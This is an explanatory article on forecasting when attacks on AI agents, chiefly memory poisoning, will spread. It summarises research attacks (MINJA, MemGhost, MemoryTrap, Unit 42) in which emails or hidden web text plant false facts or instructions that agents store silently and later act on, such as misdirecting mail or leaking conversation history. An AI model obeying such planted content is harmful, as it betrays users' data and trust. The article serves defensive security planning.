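# Forecasting when new attacks on AI systems will spread, and how far to trust threat timelines

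## Attacks on AI agents and what a threat timeline claims

A threat timeline is a claim about when a security threat will reach a stated level, such as when criminals will commonly use an attack that so far only researchers have demonstrated. Security teams rely on these claims to decide what to defend against first, because they cannot defend against everything at once. For attacks on AI systems, the claims are based on little history, since many of the products at risk are only a few years old.

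Researchers have shown that a stranger can plant false information in an AI assistant's long-term memory, with something as ordinary as an email, and that the assistant may act on it in a later conversation. They call this memory poisoning. A company that lets such an assistant handle its staff's email can add defences, but these take engineering time and may make the assistant less useful. To decide whether to do the work this quarter or next year, its security team needs to know that the attack works and have some idea of how soon attackers will start using it.

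### Agents, tools and memory

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read outside content and take actions. Definitions vary, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, defines an agent as any system that uses external tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf. This includes chat assistants that can run code, agents that browse the web, and coding agents that work inside a programmer's own environment.

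A tool is a function that the software around the model runs at the model's request, such as searching the inbox, fetching a web page or adding a calendar entry. The software then adds the result to the text that the model reads next, so the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one run of text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to this arrangement, because nothing in the structure of that text separates commands from data.

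Each connection between an agent and a service used to need its own code, so connecting 10 agents to 50 services took up to 500 separate pieces of code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released as an open standard in November 2024, reduces this work. The maker of an agent builds one MCP client, the owner of a service builds one MCP server, and any client can connect to any server, so the same 10 agents and 50 services need only 60 pieces. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) reports that the community has built thousands of servers. This matters for forecasting because MCP makes it easier to give an agent more tools, and every tool that fetches outside content gives attackers another way in.

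The model's short-term memory is the conversation so far, which is lost when the session ends. Lasting memory is a store that the software keeps between sessions. Microsoft (2026), in a warning about abuse of this feature, says assistants typically store a user's preferences, details of past projects and contacts, and standing instructions, such as always to cite sources. Dash and colleagues add records of how earlier tasks went and reusable procedures. They consider procedures the most damaging to corrupt, because a procedure directly governs what the agent does.

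### How memory poisoning works

Memory poisoning means getting false facts or instructions stored in an AI system's lasting memory, so that they affect later sessions. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, give an example. An office assistant watches a user's inbox and starts work whenever a message arrives. An attacker sends an email claiming that one of the user's colleagues has a new address, and the assistant saves it. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

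The attack works only if the outside content reaches the agent through a tool. In the office example, this happens almost automatically because the assistant processes incoming mail without waiting for the user to open it. In other cases, the user must first ask for something, such as a summary of a document or web page.

The agent then has to write the content to memory, and Dash and colleagues count four ways this can happen. The content may explicitly tell the agent to save something. The developer may have told the agent to save whatever seems relevant, in which case the agent may save a plausible falsehood without any instruction from the attacker. An agent that runs short of room condenses a long session into notes, and a claim that keeps recurring has a good chance of ending up in them. Some agents also save the steps of a finished task as a procedure for next time, including any step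 that an attacker inserted.

Next, a later session has to retrieve the entry. In the notation of *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, $c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $c_t$ is the remembered material the agent gets at the start of session $t$, $x_t$ is the user's request, $M_{t-1}$ is the memory as the previous session left it, and $\rho$ is the software's method for selecting entries. An entry stored in session 5 can therefore come back in session 6 at the earliest, and it may stay unused until session 60 if nobody mentions that colleague before then. The attacker does not control the request and can only word the entry to resemble things users are likely to ask about.

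Finally, the agent has to act on what it has retrieved. It may do something mild, such as favouring one brand in a shopping recommendation, or something more serious, such as regularly copying files to an outsider. The attack may also have no effect, if the model disregards the entry or the user spots the odd address in time.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, count an attack as successful only if the writing, the retrieval and the use all come off. The overall chance is then a product in which each factor depends on the stage before:

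$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

With invented values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, the product is about 0.38, so the overall figure can be much lower than the figure for the first stage. In laboratory tests, Torres and colleagues report roughly 98% for injection but 60% for activation. A defence that halves any one factor without changing the others halves the product.

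Attackers can also reach an agent's memory by different routes, some of which require far more access than others. Torres and colleagues object that two earlier demonstrations, AgentPoison and MINJA, gave the attacker access to the memory store or let him converse with the agent directly, which in practice would require the user's credentials. An attack by email requires no credentials, though a contractor who knows the user's projects and colleagues can write a more convincing email than a stranger can. Microsoft describes another route, a link that opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which its researchers caught companies using to promote themselves. A forecast about "memory poisoning" that doesn't specify the route could come true because of such links, even if the threat to a team worried about email hadn't changed.

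### Two neighbouring techniques

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an AI system will read, such as a web page or email, so that the system follows them. In direct prompt injection, the user supplies the hostile text. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term agent hijacking when injected instructions lead an agent to take harmful actions. For example, an email might tell an agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them.

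Prompt injection can do permanent harm. But its effect on the agent typically disappears when the conversation ends, as David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia explains in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026). To steer the next session, the attacker has to get their text in front of the agent again. With memory poisoning, one successful write to the agent's memory is enough to steer later sessions.

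Memory poisoning and prompt injection overlap, which makes incidents hard to count. According to MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, attackers can plant memories by direct or indirect prompt injection, so one incident may belong under both headings. But some injections don't touch memory, and an attacker can also poison memory without an injection, for example with a false address presented as plain fact, which contains no instruction to detect. Dash and colleagues found that defences against prompt injection leave gaps for this reason.

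Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the agent in a tool's description or output. The model reads each tool's description to work out what the tool does, while users typically see a simplified version. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) drew attention to the problem, classed it as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection, and warned that a server's operator can change a description after the user has approved the tool. Tool poisoning can also outlast a session, but wiping the agent's memory would not remove it because the hostile text is in the tool.

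The email with the false address is different because the email tool works as intended and only the message is hostile. MITRE's catalogue lists the two cases separately. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers tampering with the tool itself, and *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers hostile content that a tool retrieves.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and single flaws

Predictions about "AI threats" often combine attacks on AI systems with attacks that use AI, though the two have separate causes. Memory poisoning is an attack on an AI system. A criminal who uses a model to write phishing emails, or agents to find holes in ordinary software, is carrying out an attack with AI. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction. It matters for forecast dates because attacks with AI depend largely on what models can do for the attacker, whereas memory poisoning also requires companies to have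 deployed agents with lasting memory and access to something worth stealing. Some attacks are both, as when an attacker uses a model to write the poisoned email. Such an attack still counts towards a forecast of memory poisoning because its target is an agent's memory.

Some flaws are specific to one product, such as MemoryTrap, which Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer who copied a repository and approved a routine installation could let hostile text into the agent's memory, where it survived reboots and influenced other projects. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions that carry special authority with the model. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by one of the people involved at Cisco for OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of security risks, accepts that this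 was the right fix for that path but asks how many other tools still treat stored text as trustworthy.

An attack technique is a general way of attacking a kind of system. Unlike the flaw, it has no affected product or repair. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, does not expect anyone to solve prompt injection once and for all, for example. A vendor's fix for its memory bug is therefore weak evidence that the technique is fading, and a burst of attacks on one unpatched product is equally weak evidence that it has spread.

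### Who issues timelines, and what a complete one contains

Security vendors publish lists of predictions, often around the turn of the year, and many sell defences against the attacks they predict. Analyst firms, which sell research to corporate buyers, often predict what share of companies will do something by a given year, such as a quarter by 2028. Government agencies tend to express probabilities in words such as "likely". Academics mostly show that an attack works without predicting when it will spread, although some survey experts. Forecasting platforms, where participants make numerical forecasts, come closest to a usable format because their questions normally have a closing date and a rule for settling them. But someone has to write the question first, and there may not be one about a technique as narrow as memory poisoning.

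Much of what security teams read is less precise than this. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, written for the security vendor Forcepoint, calls memory poisoning an emerging attack class. OWASP (2025) listed memory and context poisoning among its ten leading risks for agentic applications "for 2026". Microsoft's researchers suggested in February 2026 that the promotional variant was already widespread. They may all be right, but it is hard to say what would prove any of them wrong, because "emerging" has no end date, "widespread" has no threshold, and OWASP's list doesn't give probabilities.

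A complete forecast names an event, a population, a date and a probability. Here is an invented example: "There is a 30% probability that, by 31 December 2027, at least 5% of organisations running email-reading agents with lasting memory will have found that an outsider used email to plant an entry in an agent's memory."

The event has to be something an observer could check. The sentence uses "found" instead of "suffered" because nobody can count planted entries that went unnoticed. The words "by email" exclude the promotional links.

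The percentage of organisations affected depends on which population is counted. Suppose a survey covers 10,000 organisations, 2,000 of them run such agents, and 100 of those have found a planted entry. That is 5% of the organisations with agents and 1% of the whole sample, so a forecaster who left the population vague could pick whichever figure suited him. The unit matters too. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco warns that where agents share context, one poisoned entry can spread to other users' sessions. The number of affected users could then be much higher than the number of attacks, which is a reason to count organisations.

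A forecast needs both a date and a probability. Without a date, 30% could refer to next month or to the next thirty years, and a date alone doesn't show whether the author thinks the event nearly certain or slightly more likely than not. Even one date with one probability may not be enough for the team with the assistant. If the team can have its defences in place by the end of January 2027 by starting now, or by the end of September by waiting for next year's budget, a forecast of 30% by the end of December does not show how much of that chance falls before September.

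A useful forecast would give a probability for each of several dates, such as 5% by the end of January, 20% by the end of September and 30% by the end of December. These probabilities can't fall over time, because anything that has happened by September has also happened by December. On these figures, a team that waits runs a 20% risk that the attack will pass the 5% mark before the team's defences are ready. The team's own chance of finding a planted entry is probably lower, because passing the mark requires only one organisation in twenty to find one.

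## Deciding what counts as widespread

The 5% mark in that forecast was a choice, and a forecaster who chose a different mark could reach the opposite verdict from the same events, as two statements from 2026 show. In February, Microsoft researchers suggested in *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* that memory poisoning for promotional purposes was "already widespread". In November, O'Flaherty wrote in the trade magazine IT Pro that memory poisoning was "not being broadly used by attackers just yet". Citing Kasabji, Conscia's head of threat intelligence, she reported that the attack was still mainly the work of researchers, which gave companies some time to prepare.

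Both can be right, because they count different people doing different things. The difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that one was wrong or that the threat shrank in nine months.

### What Microsoft counted

The promotional links are in buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" on companies' web pages. Each link fills in a prompt for the assistant to summarize the page and remember the company, usually as a trusted source.

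For 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts tried to put a whole sales pitch into the assistant's memory.

The researchers traced the practice to ready-made tools such as CiteMET, a freely available code package that adds these buttons to a website. Sellers of these tools promise to help a site "build presence in AI memory". Microsoft attributes the rapid spread to the tools, because a company only has to install a plugin.

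Above all, the study did not measure how often the prompts changed an assistant's memory. A web address in an email shows only that someone sent a link. Microsoft gives no figure for how many recipients clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many later answers changed. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It also says its researchers could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot.

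Microsoft's count of 31 companies doesn't measure how many assistants' memories were changed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the links reached 100,000 people and 1% of them clicked. Microsoft would have counted 31 companies whether assistants saved the instruction 40% of the time, changing 400 memories, or 1% of the time, changing 10.

The researchers also don't say how many addresses they reviewed, or how many companies use such buttons without the extra instruction, so 31 could be a large or tiny share. They describe a growing trend but give no count for an earlier period. And they would have missed any button whose link nobody had emailed, so the true number of companies may be well above 31.

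### Why both statements can be true

O'Flaherty's statement is about attackers, a word that security journalists normally use for criminals and spies. There were no criminals among the 31 companies in Microsoft's study, so the study doesn't contradict her. Another difference is that Microsoft counted attempts, whereas an attack in broad use would presumably get attackers something they want.

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains a similar split. MITRE defines the technique broadly enough to include memories that promote someone's hidden agenda, and Microsoft filed its findings under that entry. But MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique, using a scale defined in its *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means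 a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

The July edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* catalogue (2026) still graded memory poisoning as "Demonstrated", five months after Microsoft's report. MITRE may have kept the grade because Microsoft said the companies were not threat actors, or nobody at MITRE may have reconsidered it. The entry's modification date is 27 May 2026, but most of the other techniques have the same date, which suggests a bulk edit.

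### A scale of stages

A forecaster can avoid the word "widespread" by saying which stage a technique has reached. The table gives seven stages, with evidence for memory poisoning of any kind.

| Stage | What an observer needs to see | Memory poisoning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | One team makes the attack work under stated conditions | Forcepoint's test on a travel assistant |
| Reproduced by others | A separate team makes it work | Cisco's MemoryTrap, among others |
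| Packaged in a tool | Someone offers code that others can use without working out the attack | CiteMET, for promotion |
| Attempted in the wild | Attempts turn up outside research and testing | Microsoft's 50 prompts, for promotion |
| Used with confirmed harm | A victim or investigator shows that a planted entry caused a loss | No case in Microsoft's study |
| Used by several unrelated actors | Investigators trace attempts or attacks to separate groups | Microsoft's 31 companies, for promotion |
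| Routine | Security teams meet it in ordinary work, month after month | One 60-day study cannot establish this |

IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a Forcepoint test that used a web page with text hidden from human readers. The assistant stored a fake booking service from that text as a useful fact and later recommended it. Cisco delivered its attack through a code repository. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products researchers have attacked this way. These teams reproduced the technique but did not repeat one another's experiments.

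The order of the stages is only a rough guide, because a technique can skip one. Promotional links come packaged in a tool, and dozens of unrelated companies have tried them, but Microsoft's study did not confirm harm to anyone. A technique's place in the table also depends on which version the forecaster means. Promotion may be near the bottom while theft through the same kind of memory is still near the top.

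Confirmed harm is likely to lag behind actual harm. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a University of Calgary researcher describes a study of 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory. Some were hard to tell from normal behaviour for much of the interaction and became apparent only later. A company that loses money in June might have to trace the loss to an entry its agent saved in February, and may never make the connection.

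MITRE's three grades are too coarse to replace this scale. "Realized" covers everything from a single incident to daily attacks, so moving memory poisoning to that grade would show that attackers had started using it, but not that it had spread.

### Choosing a spread criterion

A spread criterion is the measurable condition under which a technique counts as widespread. The first choice in setting one is whether to count attempts or only successes. Attempts are easier to count and usually show up earlier, so they are a useful warning, but most of them may fail. For example, most of the prompt injections counted across the web may never succeed. Successes are closer to what a company fears, but victims notice only some of them and make even fewer public.

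Forecasters also have to decide whether to count planted memories that only promote a business, or just those that serve a crime. The text of the memory may not show which it is, since an honest broker and a fraudulent one could both tell an assistant to remember them as the best place to invest. One prompt in Microsoft's sample involved a web address easily confused with a well-known site's. A workable rule might count only entries that served theft, fraud, spying or sabotage, and leave out a case if the evidence doesn't show that it served one of these.

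Raw counts and shares can move in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 companies have "Summarize with AI" buttons and 31 of them (3.1%) add a memory instruction. A year later, 3,000 companies have the buttons and 62 add the instruction. The count has doubled, but the share has fallen to about 2.1%. A company that makes assistants may care about the count because it has to block every one of these instructions, while someone who wants to know how risky it is to click such a button needs the share.

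A share depends on the population it is measured in, as the invented survey of 10,000 organisations showed. Organisations with email-reading assistants would be the best population for the team's decision. But published data is less likely to exist for a narrower population, so the team may have to accept a broader one.

Someone then has to decide whether the condition has been met, and from which document. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, summarised Microsoft's findings in its monitor of AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies as "over 50", apparently because it mixed up the prompts with the companies. If a question had asked whether at least 40 companies were doing this, a judge who relied on the summary would have answered yes and a judge who read Microsoft's report would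 have answered no. The rule should therefore name the original source and a judge who made no forecast on the question. Even the original source may have an interest in the answer. Microsoft's article, for example, explains how to hunt for the links with the company's own security products.

Finally, the source may stop publishing. Microsoft's study covered one 60-day period, and the article includes no commitment to another. If a question depends on a second count that is never published, the judge can cancel the question, use a substitute source named in advance, or settle it as "no". The last option is the riskiest because it treats missing data as evidence that nothing happened.

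A change of method can distort the count just as much. If Microsoft repeated the study and added messages from Teams, its workplace chat service, the count could rise even if no new companies had joined in. A team could keep its own count instead, but it would have to start early, because the searches Microsoft suggests to its customers cover at most the past 30 days.

### Turning a vague forecast into a question

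Kasabji also predicted, in O'Flaherty's article, that attackers will use poisoned memory as "a quiet form of persistence". In security, persistence means keeping a hold on a system after a restart or a change of password. The prediction is plausible, but it has no date, and a single attacker anywhere would be enough to make it true. It could be rewritten as follows:

"Will the last edition of MITRE's ATLAS published on or before 31 December 2027 contain case studies of at least three real incidents, carried out by unrelated attackers, in which an entry planted in an AI agent's persistent memory changed what the agent did in a later session?"

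The words "in a later session" preserve Kasabji's point about persistence. The threshold of three is high enough that one unusual attacker can't settle the question, and low enough that ATLAS could plausibly record that many cases. ATLAS had only 33 case studies on all subjects in September 2025, according to MITRE's update note, so a threshold of 100 would almost guarantee a "no" however common the attack became.

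The question still needs some rules:

- An attacker is someone who intends theft, fraud, spying or sabotage. Advertising and researchers' tests don't count.
- Incidents count separately unless the case studies link them to the same group.
- The case study must cite the memory entry by its identifier, AML.T0080.000, or by whatever identifier replaces it. MITRE sometimes renames techniques, as it did when "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation".
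- If MITRE publishes no edition in the last three months of 2027, the judge cancels the question.

ATLAS is a convenient source because it is public and has moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). But a forecast on this question is partly a forecast of what people submit to MITRE and what its editors accept. Cunningham and Dotter describe a project that made submissions easier and helped add more than 20 case studies. Such work could raise the number of memory poisoning cases even if attackers did nothing new. The number could also stay at zero during a wave of attacks if the victims did not report them. A forecaster should allow for both possibilities in the probability, because the question will be settled by the number of cases in the catalogue, not the unknown number of actual attacks.

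### One body of evidence, several answers

Each criterion below is a defensible reading of "memory poisoning is widespread", or at least of "attackers are using it". The answers are based on Microsoft's study and MITRE's July 2026 catalogue.

| Criterion | Answer |
|---|---|
| At least 25 organisations have tried to plant memories, for any purpose | Yes, Microsoft counted 31 |
| At least 40 organisations have tried | Not shown, since 31 is only a minimum |
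| MITRE grades memory poisoning "Realized" | No |
| At least three unrelated criminal groups have used it with confirmed harm | Not shown, since Microsoft found no criminals |
| At least 5% of organisations with email-reading agents have found an entry that an outsider planted by email | Unknown, since neither source measures this |

Memory poisoning had already become widespread by February 2026 under the loosest criterion, but the date is still open under the criterion about criminal groups. Someone who predicted in 2025 that it would be "widespread by mid-2026" could be judged right or wrong depending on the criterion, so the criterion has to be fixed before anyone can score the prediction.

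The right criterion depends on the decision. A purchasing department that asks an assistant to compare suppliers has good reason to worry about the promotional links, and 31 companies may be enough for it to consider them widespread. The team with the email assistant would learn little from that count because it is worried about attacks that arrive by a different route.

That team may do best to write several questions, for example one each on the first confirmed theft through a poisoned memory, the third unrelated attacker and the 5% mark. The theft question would probably be answered first. If the answer was yes, the team would have a reason to raise its probabilities for the other two while it still had time to build defences.

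## What laboratory attacks say about future use

A security team that wants to estimate the probability of the first theft through a poisoned memory has little evidence beyond researchers' experiments. Each experiment is a proof of concept, which shows that an attack can work under the conditions the researchers state. It usually doesn't establish what the attack costs to prepare, how reliably it works on systems the researchers didn't set up, whether criminals could get the same access, whether they would profit, or how soon anyone would notice.

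### MINJA and the health-record test

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested whether an ordinary user of an agent could corrupt the answers it gives other users. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker only types queries. These can affect other users because the agent keeps one memory for everyone and retrieves similar past queries as examples when it answers a new one. For instance, the attacker asks about one patient and adds a claim that this patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent repeats the claim in its answer, and the software saves the query and answer to memory. Over several rounds, the attacker trims the added text until the memory contains normal-looking queries with corrupted answers.

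The team tested three agents, which handled health records, online shopping and general-knowledge questions, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o models. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries planted a bad record, and 76.8% of later queries about the victim produced the reasoning the attacker wanted. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on a set of hospital records called MIMIC-III to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o. Later accounts often give the two averages as "over 95%" and "over 70%".

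Ordinary use of the agent can weaken the attack. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on the MIMIC-III hospital records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% on a second set of hospital records and on the shopping site.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) objected that a working hospital agent would already hold correct records, including some about the targeted patient. When the agent's memory was empty, their version of the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. After they added six legitimate memories, two of them about the same patient, success fell to under 7% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama. It rose again to 38% and 27%, respectively, when the agent retrieved ten memories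 per query instead of three. This fits Dash and colleagues' finding that agents are more exposed when they write and retrieve memories more freely.

The fall from 62% comes from a single pair of patients and 50 variants of the attack prompt. The two set-ups also differed in other ways. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues planted two attack queries, and their agent matched queries by spelling, whereas Dong and colleagues used 15, and the MINJA agents mainly matched queries by meaning. The critique therefore shows only that a high success rate can depend on a nearly empty memory, not that MINJA's figures were wrong. It also claims that the millions of records in a real hospital would make the attack very difficult, which is plausible but untested.

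For the team with the email assistant, the shared memory matters more than any of these percentages. If each employee's assistant has its own memory, Torres and colleagues' objection applies, and an outsider would first need an employee's credentials.

Details like these can get lost in press coverage. TechRadar attributed MINJA's success rates to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, the models from the critique.

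### MemGhost

MemGhost is closer to what the team fears, because the attacker only has to send one email. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write these emails by trying out drafts on an imitation agent. They then placed the finished emails among harmless ones in a test inbox. The main targets were OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and an agent the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK.

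An attempt counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, gave nothing away in its reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of that memory. The table shows the success rates. In background runs the agent checks the inbox on a schedule, and in foreground runs the user asks it to. For the last column, the researchers also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done.

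| Agent and model | Background | Foreground | Foreground, with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

The 1.8% is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of those runs. Its reply nearly always revealed something about the attack, but a user who didn't read the reply would be little safer than before.

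The 87.5% success rate comes from 49 successes in 56 test cases, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 76% to 94%. Zhang and colleagues also selected their cases, keeping only the 108 of 200 candidates in which the false memory changed OpenClaw's behaviour when they inserted it directly. They used 52 for training and 56 for testing. If the 92 discarded cases had always failed, the success rate over all 200 would be about 47%. But criminals could also test false memories on a copy of OpenClaw and drop those that didn't work, so the higher figure may be fairer for a careful attacker.

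The training made a large difference on the stronger models. Hand-written emails asking the agent to silently save something never fully succeeded on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, but the simplest of them succeeded in 78.6% of background runs on Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheaper model. The skill an attacker needs therefore depends partly on which model the victim's agent uses.

### Demonstrations on commercial products

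*When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on a travel assistant that the researchers built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. For the attack to work, the user had to give the assistant a link to a hostile web page. Hidden text on the page corrupted the summary that the software saves after each session, and in later sessions the assistant sent the user's conversation history to an outside server.

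The researchers kept Amazon's default templates but left its optional protection, Guardrails, switched off. Amazon responded that Guardrails, with its policy against prompt attacks, protects effectively against the attack. The researchers did not test that claim. Their demonstration is evidence only about customers who leave Guardrails off, and a forecaster would need to know how many do.

MemoryTrap required more from its victim, who had to approve an installation from an untrusted repository. According to Cisco, the installed package ran the attacker's code, and the poisoned Claude Code then recommended storing secret keys directly in source files. But an attacker who can already run code on a programmer's machine may be able to steal the keys without poisoning the agent's memory. MemoryTrap is therefore better evidence of how long an attacker could keep influencing an agent than of how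 the attacker would first gain that influence.

Forcepoint's travel assistant is weaker evidence than either. Faizan presents an illustrative scenario and a short program that uses fixed text patterns instead of a language model, and he calls the program a concept rather than a full attack. The program makes the logic easy to follow, but without a model it can't show how often the attack would work. Unit 42's assistant is a better example of a technique at the "demonstrated" stage.

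The University of Calgary study is mainly about detection, and its count of 2,614 simulated attacks does not measure how common real attacks are. According to the researcher's account in Homeland Security Newswire, two of the four types of attack studied, slow drift and hidden triggers, could escape checks that looked at only one step at a time. A laboratory test that stops early may therefore miss some successful attacks.

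### From a laboratory rate to a real one

To estimate how often an attack would work outside the laboratory, a forecaster can multiply the laboratory rate by the chance of each further condition that a real attack must meet. MemGhost's tests began with the email already in the inbox. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 30% of the attacker's emails get past mail filters and 20% of recipients have an agent that reads the inbox and keeps lasting memory. Then:

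$$0.875 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.0525$$

About 5% of the emails would succeed. This is a rate per email, so it is unrelated to the forecast that 5% of organisations will find a planted entry. To derive one from the other, the forecaster would also need to know how many emails attackers send and to whom, which no laboratory can measure.

The invented inputs affect the result more than the measured one does. Using the 71.4% from Sonnet 4.6 instead of 87.5% lowers the result only to about 4%. If 5% of recipients had a suitable agent instead of 20%, the result would be about 1%.

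The factors may also depend on one another. Companies that adopt agents early may have stricter mail filters than most. If only 10% of emails reached people with suitable agents, the share that succeed would fall to under 2%. An email reworded to get past a filter may also be less effective on the agent. Attackers can, however, raise their success rate by choosing their targets. If they found a list on which 90% of people had suitable agents, about 24% of the emails would succeed.

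Treating repeated attempts as independent can overstate their chance of success. If every email had its own 5.25% chance, the probability that at least one of 20 emails to the same person would succeed would be $1 - 0.9475^{20}$, or about 66%. But no number of emails will work on someone without a suitable agent, so the probability for a randomly chosen recipient can't be above 20%.

An attack that succeeds 5% of the time can still be profitable if attempts are cheap. A thousand emails would poison about 52 agents, and if sending the emails cost $50, one theft of $100 would more than cover the cost. An attack that took a week's work per target would probably not be worthwhile at the same success rate.

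Forecasters should replace the invented figures when they find better ones. In July 2026, Yechao Zhang, MemGhost's first author, told The Hacker News about another test, in which the team sent its emails from an ordinary Gmail account to a Gmail inbox connected to OpenClaw. The emails reached the inbox, though filters caught some variants, and the agent saved the planted text in more than half of the cases. In the original background runs on GPT-5.4, about nine in ten saved memories later affected the agent. If the same holds here, and "more than half" is a share of all emails sent, including those the filters stopped, the chance that an email gets through and the attack works is at least 0.45, compared with 0.26 in the invented example. If the 20% for suitable agents stays the same, the result rises to about 9%. This is only a rough update, because the test was not in the published paper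 and a company's mail filters may be stricter than Gmail's.

### Details that should move a forecast

An attack on a product that many people already use should raise a forecast more than one on an agent the researchers built themselves, and more still if it carries over to other products. Zhang and colleagues got success rates of 80.4% and 82.1% in background runs on two other agents, NanoClaw and Hermes, without tuning their emails to either. The memory software matters too. In *MemoryDojo*, 60.75% of attempts to insert poison into a memory system called Mem0 succeeded, rising to 77.42% after the researchers optimised the text. Success rates can also go out of date quickly, as the fall between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 suggests.

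The forecast should also rise if the attack worked against defences that people use. MemGhost got past a filter called DataSentinel about 92% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test the arrangement that OpenClaw told The Hacker News it advises, in which a separate agent with no memory or file access reads untrusted mail and passes on only a summary. A defence can also look good because it blocks everything. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried a filter that scored each memory for trustworthiness. With GPT-4o-mini it rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash it accepted 82 entries, 54 of them malicious.

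More people can attempt an attack that requires less access, so MemGhost should raise a forecast more than MINJA or MemoryTrap. The routes open to outsiders may also be more effective. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poison in a tool's output corrupted them more often than poison in the user's input.

A result is more trustworthy when an unconnected team repeats it. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues repeated the MINJA attack before they criticised it, and their 62% with an empty memory is close to the original 57.0% on MIMIC-III. For MemGhost, The Hacker News reported that the team was releasing its test cases but withholding the program that writes the emails. Other researchers can therefore run the same tests with their own attacks, while criminals would have to build their own generator.

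Other teams' failures are also evidence. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that was good at planting memories. But the victim agent could look up the facts with its tools, and it frequently gave the true answer even after seeing the false one. An agent that checks a colleague's address in the company directory before sending a message may be similarly hard to fool.

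Finally, a forecaster should find out whether the vendor has fixed the flaw, and which part of the attack the fix stops. In 2024 the researcher Johann Rehberger planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak a user's data. OpenAI closed the route the data took out, according to The Hacker News, but untrusted content could still write to the memory. That fix should lower a forecast of data theft by this method much more than a forecast of false advice. OpenClaw's policy in July 2026 was that prompt injection alone did not qualify for a fix, but OpenClaw was considering confirmation prompts for memories that come from outside content. If the team's vendor introduced such a prompt, the 0.875 would no longer apply, and the team would need a new estimate that allowed for how often its staff click "yes" without reading.

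## Counting attacks outside the laboratory

MemGhost's tests show what one well-made email can do to an agent, but not how many criminals are sending such emails. To estimate that, forecasters need evidence from systems in ordinary use, which comes from five main sources.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | Instructions planted on public pages | Emails, private documents, pages behind a login |
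| Telemetry | Attempts against a security firm's customers | Everyone else, and attacks the product doesn't recognise |
| Incident reports | Real harm, sometimes with a full account of the attack | Attacks that victims never noticed or kept quiet about |
| Decoy systems | What attackers do to a target that looks easy | Attackers who choose their victims or spot the decoy |
| Criminal forums | Techniques that criminals discuss or sell | Private use, and whether the goods work |

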